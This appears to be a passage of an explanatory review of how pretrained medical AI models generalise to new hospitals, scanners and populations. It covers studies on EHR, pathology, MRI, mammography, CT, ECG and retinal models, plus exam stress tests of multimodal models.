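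All the patients came from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers trained the formulas on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on later admissions up to 2021. For comparison, they trained the same kind of formula directly on counts of each patient's codes.

On the tasks where performance declined over time, the AUC fell by an average of 3% with pretraining and 7% with the counts. For intensive care admission in the latest period, it fell by 3.3% with pretraining and 8.0% with the counts. For readmission within 30 days, it fell more with pretraining (7.3%) than with the counts (4.4%). Calibration results were mixed.

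The pretrained models differ from the count-based models in design as well as pretraining, so the researchers also trained networks of the same design from scratch. The pretrained versions did as well or better, except in calibration on two tasks in the latest years. The pretraining data included no test patients. Larger pretraining sets gave better results in a further experiment, but they also contained more recent records, so part of the benefit may come from those records being closer in time to the test data.

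In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network at a children's hospital in Toronto, where the median age was 7, and a hospital in Boston, where it was 56. The network had been pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, or about 1.8 billion clinical events by the estimate in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*. The researchers averaged the AUC over eight tasks, such as predicting anemia or death in hospital.

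| | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford network, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford network after more pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The unchanged network's advantage over the conventional model was not statistically significant at either hospital (p = 0.18 and 0.23). It became significant only after the researchers continued pretraining on the new hospital's records. This extra pretraining excluded the test patients, but it still counts as local adjustment because it used data from the new site.

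The researchers trained the final formula on labels from the new hospital in every version, even the one with the "unchanged" network. The study therefore shows that a hospital can build on another hospital's pretraining, but not whether a finished model would stay accurate at a new hospital. After the extra pretraining, 128 labelled examples were enough to match the average AUC of the conventional model trained on all of the thousands of local examples.

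Part of the difficulty was that the Stanford network recognised only some of the codes the other hospitals used. It processed 51% fewer coded events in Toronto than a network pretrained there from scratch, and 31% fewer in Boston. Pretraining on more varied patients would not fix this unless their records also used the missing codes.

### Newer models for skin and eyes

*Transformer-Based Foundation Learning for Robust and Data-Efficient Skin Disease Imaging* (Nasir, Alshaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a network pretrained on unlabelled close-up photographs of skin lesions. The paper reports gains of 3.5% to 5.8% over comparable models without this pretraining when the models were moved between three public datasets (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2). With 10% of the labels, the pretrained model performed about as well as fully trained baselines.

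How much this shows about new clinics depends on which images were used in pretraining. If they included unlabelled images from a test dataset, the network had already adapted to that dataset's cameras and lighting. ISIC 2018 and HAM10000 also probably share many images, so training on one and testing on the other would partly test the network on images from its own training dataset.

Results for eye models are mixed too. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* found sensitivities of 0.88 to 0.96 and specificities of 0.85 to 0.93 for retinal diseases, and several models performed well on external data. *A test-time clinically adaptive framework for detecting multiple fundus diseases* describes RetExpert, which combines pretrained eye models and adapts them during use. On three datasets from new populations, its AUC for diabetic retinopathy that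 needs referral was between 0.84 and 0.86. It did better than other eye foundation models but worse than specialised retinopathy systems, which suggests that detecting many diseases with one model reduced its performance on this one. Its AUCs for glaucoma were higher, at 0.955 and 0.959 on photographs centred on different parts of the retina.

### Fine-tuning can damage good features

Developers usually fine-tune every weight in a pretrained network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) show in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this can damage pretrained features that would have worked elsewhere.

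Suppose severity is the sum of two disease signs, x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ never occurs at the home hospital. Pretraining has produced a feature, h = x₁ + x₂, that equals severity. The model multiplies this feature by a final weight v, which starts at zero. If developers train only v, it rises to 1 and the model predicts severity correctly at every hospital.

Full fine-tuning changes the feature as well. It raises both v and the strength of x₁ until their product reaches 1, with v at about 0.79 and the strength of x₁ at about 1.27. The strength of x₂ stays at 1 because no home patient has that sign. The model still makes perfect predictions at home, but at a hospital where the second sign occurs, it gives that sign only 79% of the correct weight.

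One remedy is to train the final layer first, then the whole network. In this example, v would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so nothing would need to change. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on everyday photographs, drawings and satellite images.

| Training after pretraining | Average home accuracy | Average outside accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
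| Final layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Final layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A developer who chose between the first two methods by their scores on home data would pick the one that did worse elsewhere. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used outside data to decide when to stop.

Full fine-tuning was better when the outside images closely resembled the home ones, and could be better when the pretrained features were poor. None of the ten outside datasets was medical, so the size of the effect in clinical models is uncertain. Both health-record studies kept the network frozen while training the final formula, which avoids this kind of damage.

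### Failures that a better start can't prevent

Even perfect fine-tuning leaves a more basic limit. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove that, for a simple classifier trained by gradient descent, the final weights have two parts:

final weights = part fixed by the training data + part kept from the starting weights

The second part affects only inputs that vary in ways the training data never do. In the two-cue example, the home data determine the first part, which is weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Starting weights of 0.8 and 0 add 0.4 and −0.4, giving final weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The starting weights matter because no home patient has the disease sign without the scanner mark.

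In the structural version of the example, where the mark carries extra information, the home data determine both weights. The starting weights then have no effect on the final ones, so pretraining can't reduce the error at the new hospital.

Pretraining can therefore fix an underspecified failure, where the home data don't determine which cue the model uses, but not a structural one. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because if the two cues almost always agree in the home data, stopping training on those data early preserves some of the benefit of pretraining.

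Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the distinction by adding coloured tints to ImageNet photographs. They used the kind of line that Miller and colleagues had found to predict pretrained models' outside accuracy from their home accuracy, then measured how far the models exceeded that prediction. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when the tint predicted the label in training but not in the test, which resembles the case of a scanner that the home hospital uses mainly for sicker patients. It gave a substantial advantage when the tint appeared only in the test, which resembles the case of a new camera.

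A move to another hospital often combines the two. More pretraining data won't necessarily help with the first, either. On new photographs that closely resembled ImageNet, none of 55 pretrained models exceeded the prediction by more than 1.8 percentage points, although the largest had a billion weights and had learned from 2 billion image-text pairs. Judged by the same standard, the REMEDIS results differ by task. For skin conditions, the home and outside scores rose by almost the same amount over the ImageNet baseline, while for metastases the outside score rose more.

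Bias in the home data needs a separate remedy, which can be combined with pretraining. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models learn to use sex as a cue for hair colour. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the full collection barely reduced this reliance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a set of just 64 images, all of women, pairing each original with a copy in which they had changed the hair colour. Fine-tuning on this set gave high overall accuracy and much better results for the group the model had handled worst.

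A hospital can't edit a disease into a scan as easily, but it can choose fine-tuning cases so that the proportion of ill patients is the same for every scanner. Pretraining makes this more practical because the balanced set can be small. In the hair-colour experiment, however, balancing the groups this way worked less well than editing the images.

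## Tests of pretrained medical models on unfamiliar hospitals and devices

Pretraining also involves random choices, so it can be underspecified in the same way as task-specific training. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with everyday photographs, comparing their standard image classifier with a larger network that had first learned from about 300 million pictures. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at odd angles and in unexpected places, average accuracy was 25.9% for the standard classifier and 52.0% for the pretrained network. But copies of the pretrained network with different random seeds still performed differently on the stress tests.

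The same researchers pretrained a language model five times on the same text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times. Each fine-tuned model's behaviour on stress tests depended partly on which pretraining run it came from. A hospital that downloads a public foundation model can vary the seed in fine-tuning, but every model it builds inherits the quirks of a single pretraining run, as do the models that other hospitals build from the same download.

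Developers of medical foundation models don't consistently test them at other hospitals. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 peer-reviewed studies and found that they inconsistently reported tests across centres and scanners. The review excluded studies that only benchmark existing models, though much of the evidence comes from such studies.

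### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathology laboratories stain and scan tissue, and both steps leave traces in the image. A pathology foundation model turns each tile, a small square of the scanned slide, into a list of numbers, and tiles with similar lists are called neighbours. In 2025, de Jong and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether neighbours tend to show similar biology or come from the same hospital.

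Take a tumour tile from hospital A. A nearby tumour tile from hospital B suggests that the model groups tiles by biology, while a nearby healthy tile from hospital A suggests that it groups them by hospital. The robustness index counts such neighbours over all tiles:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue type from another hospital, and OS is the number with another tissue type from the same hospital. If SO is 30 and OS is 10, the index is 0.75. Tumour tiles from hospital A don't count, because they would be close whether tiles were grouped by tissue type or by hospital.

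*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) reports that all ten pathology models tested by de Jong and colleagues strongly encoded which hospital an image came from, and that their errors were linked to the hospital. A later benchmark, PathoROB, extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres. Its developers reported that weakly robust features can cause serious diagnostic errors, and that more robust models reduced this risk but did not remove it.

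*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tests 20 pathology models on lymph-node tissue from the Camelyon collection. It classifies each tile twice by a vote among its nearest neighbours, once as tumour or healthy tissue and once by the hospital it came from. The table shows four of these models and DINOv2-B, a comparison network trained on everyday photographs.

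| Model | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.774 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 |

CONCHv1.5 and Hibou-L recognised tumours with the same accuracy, but their robustness indexes were near opposite ends of the scale. This closely resembles underspecification, although these models differ in design and training data and don't come from one pipeline. DINOv2-B had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models but recognised tumours less well than any of them.

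The index ignores most of a tile's closest neighbours because they share both its tissue type and its hospital. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to a model's score, and different models were scored on different tiles. To fix this, Grisi and colleagues search outward from every tile until they find enough neighbours with the same tissue type from other hospitals and enough with a different tissue type from the same hospital, then compare the average distances to the two groups. By this measure, the typical tile lay closer to matching tissue from other hospitals in 13 of the 20 models. Tiles that did not fit this pattern made up about 9% of the total in GenBio-PathFM, the lowest share of any model, and 99% in Hibou-L.

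A hospital signature in the features is harmful only when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis, as in the pneumonia experiment of Zech and colleagues. Grisi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' features, and the classifiers built on features with better margins tended to lose less accuracy to shortcuts.

### Brain scans with the same information in different places

An MRI scanner can produce several kinds of image, called sequences, which differ in how bright fluid and tissue appear. Luu and Tuchinov studied why features fail on new datasets by testing whether they could be used to identify a scan's sequence. They took 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets and computed eight sets of features for each scan. Four sets came from foundation models, and the other four came from simpler sources, including a network with random weights. For each feature set, they trained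 a linear classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out.

Every set of features was enough to identify the sequence within each dataset, but most failed on an unseen dataset. The usual explanation is that the features also contain information about which dataset a scan came from. Luu and Tuchinov tried four ways of removing this information, including CORAL and adversarial training related to DANN, but none improved performance on the unseen dataset.

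Their own explanation is that the features encode the difference between sequences differently in each dataset. Suppose each scan has two features. In dataset A, one sequence sits at (1, 0) and another at (−1, 0), so a classifier learns to use the sign of the first feature. If dataset B puts them at (6, 0) and (4, 0), the classifier gives both the same label, but subtracting B's average of (5, 0) fixes the error. If B puts them at (0, 1) and (0, −1), subtracting the average doesn't help, because the sequences differ only in the second feature, which the classifier ignores.

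The researchers measured this with the cosine of the angle between the direction that separates a sequence in the new dataset and the average direction in the training datasets. The cosine is 1 if the directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles, as in the last example. It explained which datasets classification failed on, both for the sequence and for the patient's sex.

Only 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which were pretrained on scans of many organs, encoded the sequence consistently enough to work on new datasets. The brain-specific models, BrainIAC and BrainFM, did no better than the untrained network. After checking whether network design, image scaling or overlapping data could explain the difference, the researchers attributed it to pretraining. This supports the argument that varied pretraining data helps models learn stable features.

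Identifying a sequence is much easier than diagnosing a disease. The networks stayed frozen throughout, and fine-tuning them might align the directions. A different classifier on the same features might also do better, as it did when Teney and colleagues retrained the final step on Camelyon17.

### Mammograms from four countries

Luu and Tuchinov cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which pretraining on mammograms did not guarantee robustness to new datasets. Nguyen's team trained classifiers on frozen features from 15 networks, using three mammography datasets, and tested them on twelve others. A general-purpose vision model remained competitive. Luu and Tuchinov also cite a study in which Germani and colleagues combined ten mammography datasets and found that errors, confidence and calibration varied with the dataset.

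In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) fine-tuned five pretrained networks on the same American collection of scanned film mammograms. ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, DINOv2 on 142 million everyday images, Rad-DINO on about 5 million chest X-rays, and Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM on mammograms. All five networks had the same labels, patient split and image preprocessing, and each was fine-tuned with three random seeds.

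On the home test, ResNet-50 had the highest AUC, 0.867, and the other four models scored between 0.703 and 0.847. When the researchers then tested the models on mammograms from China, India and the United Kingdom, every model's AUC fell by between 0.165 and 0.320. With thresholds that cleared 95% of women without cancer, the models caught 31% to 47% of cancers at home but only 11% to 22% abroad.

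The ranking also changed. Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM did significantly better than ResNet-50 on the Indian images, as did Mammo-CLIP on the Chinese ones. A developer who picked the network with the best home score would have missed a better one for each country. But all five networks did poorly abroad, so picking the best one would have recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

The move from film to digital machines can't be the whole cause, because the British images were scanned film too. The patients and case mix also differed. Cancer was present in 70% of the Chinese images and 16% of the British ones. Frequency alone doesn't change the AUC, but collections assembled so differently probably also differ in how hard their cases are. All five models were trained for the task on one fairly small, old-fashioned collection, so their performance may have dropped more than that of a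 model fine-tuned on modern images from several hospitals.

### Bowel injuries among other injuries

An unfamiliar mix of patients can cause problems for a model even when the hospitals and scanners stay the same. In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CT scans of patients with abdominal injuries from 23 centres. The task was to detect bowel injury, which is rare and easy to miss. Only 71 of the 3,147 training patients had a bowel injury.

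The researchers compared two foundation models with three task-specific ones. They used MedCLIP, which was pretrained on medical images paired with text, without training it for the task. They kept RadDINO's network frozen and trained only a simple final classifier. The test included 42 patients with bowel injury and 58 without, all of whom had an injury to the liver, spleen or kidney. Another 50 patients had nothing wrong in the abdomen.

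| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity, healthy abdomen | Specificity, other organ injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP (foundation) | 0.64 | 90.5% | 84.0% | 32.8% |
| RadDINO (foundation) | 0.68 | 78.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| CNN (task-specific) | 0.64 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Transformer (task-specific) | 0.58 | 42.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Team Oxygen (task-specific) | 0.64 | 40.5% | 100% | 87.9% |

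When another organ was injured, specificity was 50 to 51 points lower for the foundation models and 12 to 41 points lower for the task-specific ones. Raythatha and colleagues suggest that the foundation models detect an abnormality but don't identify which organ is affected. For example, free fluid from a torn liver can look like a sign of bowel injury.

The table suggests that much of the gap between the two groups of models comes from where their thresholds are set. Across all five models, the more bowel injuries a model caught, the more false alarms it raised. Sensitivity and specificity in the injured patients add up to between 119% and 129% for every model, and the AUCs are close together. MedCLIP and Team Oxygen have the same AUC in these patients, 0.64, but MedCLIP's threshold is much more lenient.

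The comparison group may also account for part of the drop in four of the five models. Its 50 patients with a healthy abdomen came from the data those four were trained on, which may have inflated their specificity in this group. MedCLIP wasn't trained on that data, so its 51-point drop doesn't have this problem. The test shows fairly convincingly that other injuries lower the specificity of all five models, but it's weak evidence that pretraining makes the drop larger.

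### Heart recordings from several hospitals in one batch

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2026), Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues pretrained a network on 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. They used contrastive learning, training the network to pick out a second recording of the same patient from a batch.

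At first, each batch mixed recordings from all four sources. If the sources are about equally common, three-quarters of the wrong answers come from a different source than the correct one, and the network can reject them by recognising the source without learning anything about the heart. In a batch with N candidates, random guessing gives a loss of ln N. Recognising the source leaves N/4 candidates and lowers the loss by ln 4, or about 1.4, to ln(N/4). If every recording in the batch comes from one source, recognising that source doesn't lower the loss.

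Khattak and colleagues therefore pretrained a second network on the same ECGs, drawing each batch from a single source. They froze both networks, trained a small predictor on labelled recordings from Boston, and tested it unchanged on recordings from elsewhere.

| Test data | Age error in years: mixed, single-source | AUC for sex: mixed, single-source |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (home) | 7.88, 7.83 | 0.939, 0.937 |
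| Brazil | 24.23, 7.96 | 0.600, 0.935 |
| Shanghai | 14.33, 7.38 | 0.659, 0.942 |
| UK Biobank | 5.79, 5.88 | 0.974, 0.977 |
| Germany | 7.79, 7.68 | 0.937, 0.947 |

With mixed batches, the average age error in Brazil was three times as large as in Boston. Predicting the average Brazilian age for everyone would have given an error of about 15 years, assuming ages were roughly normally distributed. Mixed batches also worsened clinical predictions. In Shanghai, the AUC for detecting a weakly pumping heart was 0.581 with mixed batches and 0.965 with single-source ones.

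The two networks performed almost equally in Boston, and changing only the composition of the batches removed nearly all of the drop in performance in Brazil and Shanghai. This suggests underspecified pretraining rather than a structural failure.

The mixed network's results also varied between runs, as underspecification predicts. The researchers trained the predictor ten times on the network's features. Based on the reported uncertainty, the standard deviation of the ten age errors was about 0.01 years (three days) in Boston and eight or nine years in Brazil.

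The pretraining data included Brazil and Shanghai but not UK Biobank or the German collection, and the mixed network did well on the latter two. This makes sense if pretraining taught the network to separate the four sources it had seen. Recordings from a new source had no region of their own, so they may have landed among familiar ones. Single-source batches made little difference on these two collections and slightly worsened the result for age in UK Biobank. The large gains therefore apply to hospitals that contributed pretraining data, not to new ones.

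### Retinal photographs from London and Shanghai

Results from retinal photographs look much more reassuring. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained one network on 904,170 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on the same number from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai. The London patients averaged 69 years old and were ethnically diverse, while the Shanghai patients averaged 47 and were all Chinese. The two sets of photographs also came from different camera models. The researchers trained such a pair of networks with each of two methods, DINOv2 and one in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

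The researchers then adapted each network to detect diabetic eye disease and predict strokes. On the Shanghai tasks, the two networks performed about equally well in every comparison. On the London tasks, the London network was significantly better in three of twelve comparisons, all three on stroke prediction. On six public datasets, 18 of 24 comparisons showed no significant difference, and neither network was consistently better in the other six.

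The ages of the patients in the pretraining data affected performance. Only 1.5% of the London pretraining photographs came from people under 40, compared with 28% in Shanghai. In one test of retinopathy detection in London patients, the Shanghai network's AUC was 0.073 higher than the London network's for people under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. Adding artificial images to balance the ages in pretraining reduced the gap. The researchers saw no comparable effect of sex or ethnicity.

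The heart and eye studies tested different things, so their apparently opposite results do not conflict. Zhou and colleagues trained the final classifier with labels from the dataset on which they tested it. Khattak and colleagues trained theirs on Boston data and tested it elsewhere. When Khattak and colleagues also trained and tested the predictor on the same source, their mixed network performed best, with an average AUC of 0.955 for predicting sex, compared with 0.924 to 0.942 for networks pretrained on a single source. Features that identify the hospital cause little trouble when each hospital supplies its own labels for training.

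The pretraining differed too. Each retinal network was pretrained on a single cohort, so it had no other cohort to distinguish from its own. It also learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which doesn't involve rejecting images from elsewhere. To find out which difference matters more, researchers would have to pretrain a retinal network on both cohorts together, train a classifier in London and test it unchanged in Shanghai.

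### Which comparisons isolate the pretraining

These studies differ in how much they hold constant, which affects what their results can be blamed on.

| Comparison | Network design | Labels for the task | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, two kinds of batch | Same | Same | Same |
| Retina, London or Shanghai | Same | Same | Different, equal in number |
| Brain MRI, eight sets of features | Different, with some controls | Same | Different |
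| Mammography, five networks | Different | Same | Different |
| Pathology, 20 models | Different | Same | Different |
| Bowel injury, five models | Different | Same, but MedCLIP used none | Different |

The ECG experiment gives the clearest evidence of a cause because it is the only one that changes just a single step of pretraining. The retinal comparison isolates the choice of pretraining data, but the datasets also differ in age, ethnicity, cameras and disease. In mammography, DINOv2 and Rad-DINO share one network design, Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM share another, and ResNet-50 uses a third. ResNet-50 is also pretrained, so its good score on home data shows that pretraining on everyday photographs can match pretraining on medical images, not that pretraining is useless.

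### Exam questions without the picture

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 accept both text and images, and developers often report their scores on medical exam questions. Topol (2026) announced in June that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests of such models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he judged the models not ready.

*The Illusion of Readiness*, an earlier preprint by Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), describes in detail tests of this kind on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for newer ones.

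The researchers first removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of the questions can evidently be answered without the image, which is more a fault of the test than of the model.

They then selected 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

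The wrong options had helped GPT-5 answer questions without the image. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant options from other questions, its score without the image dropped to 20%, the level of chance. With the image, its score rose to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Some of the original success may also have come from memorization, because many of the questions are available online.

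In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This suggests that the model had learned to associate particular images with answers, but the researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

Gu and colleagues' tests undermine the use of exam scores as evidence of readiness, but using a shortcut on an exam is a different problem from failing at a new hospital. The tests didn't compare hospitals or scanners, and a clinic doesn't provide five diagnoses to choose from. A model that exploits the answer options could still read an unfamiliar scan well. GPT-5 clearly used the images, because its score on the 175 selected questions was almost 29 points higher with them.

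### Retraining on matched tissue

Because pathology models encode the scanner and stain, one remedy is to retrain them on images that differ only in these. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes one such method, SPECTRA. It uses a public collection of 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The images are aligned by computer so that the same spot can be found on every slide.

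At each step, the network is shown 900 spots under two combinations of scanner and stain. It has to match a tile from one combination to the same spot among the 900 tiles from the other. All the candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising the scanner or stain doesn't help. The single-source ECG batches work on the same principle. SPECTRA trains less than 5% as many weights as the original network contains, and the best results came within 200 steps.

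The researchers applied it to seven pathology models, and PathoROB's robustness index rose for all of them. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.470 to 0.836, while Virchow2, already the most robust, went from 0.861 to 0.909. On average, neighbouring tiles predicted the tissue type about as accurately as before, which suggests that the models could recognise tissue without the traces of scanner and stain.

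These scores may be slightly inflated because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each network to keep. But average scores also rose on separate tests, including 38 slide-classification tasks. Calibration got worse for several models. The comparison holds the network design constant and uses the same labels before and after the repair. It doesn't test a finished diagnostic model at a new hospital, so the benefit there is inferred from the better features.

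Matched images probably explain why SPECTRA succeeded when removing the dataset's signature didn't help in the brain-scan study. Images of the same tissue from two scanners show which differences are technical much more directly than dataset names do. In the brain-scan study, Luu and Tuchinov gave their methods only the name of each scan's dataset. Because different datasets contain different patients and diseases, a method that removes everything distinctive about a dataset may remove real anatomy too.

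### Fine-tuning at the new hospital

Hospitals that can't obtain matched images can still use their own labels to correct a model's predicted risks. The simplest correction that Gabbualoy and colleagues tried was temperature scaling, which divides the logit of every predicted risk by the same number. It reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk by only 0.01 to 0.05, and calibration abroad remained unacceptable for clinical use.

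Fine-tuning the network itself can improve performance more. Gabbualoy and colleagues cite an earlier mammography model from New York whose AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76 in Australia. They report that performance recovered after fine-tuning on local cases, though their two accounts differ on which version of the model recovered. They also cite Mammo-FM, whose AUC on Vietnamese mammograms was 0.83 without training for the task and 0.93 after full fine-tuning.

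The Vietnamese result compares a model with no labelled training to one fine-tuned on local labels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from learning the task and how much from adapting to Vietnam. To separate the two, a study could fine-tune an identical copy of the model on labels from another country and test both fine-tuned copies on the same Vietnamese patients.
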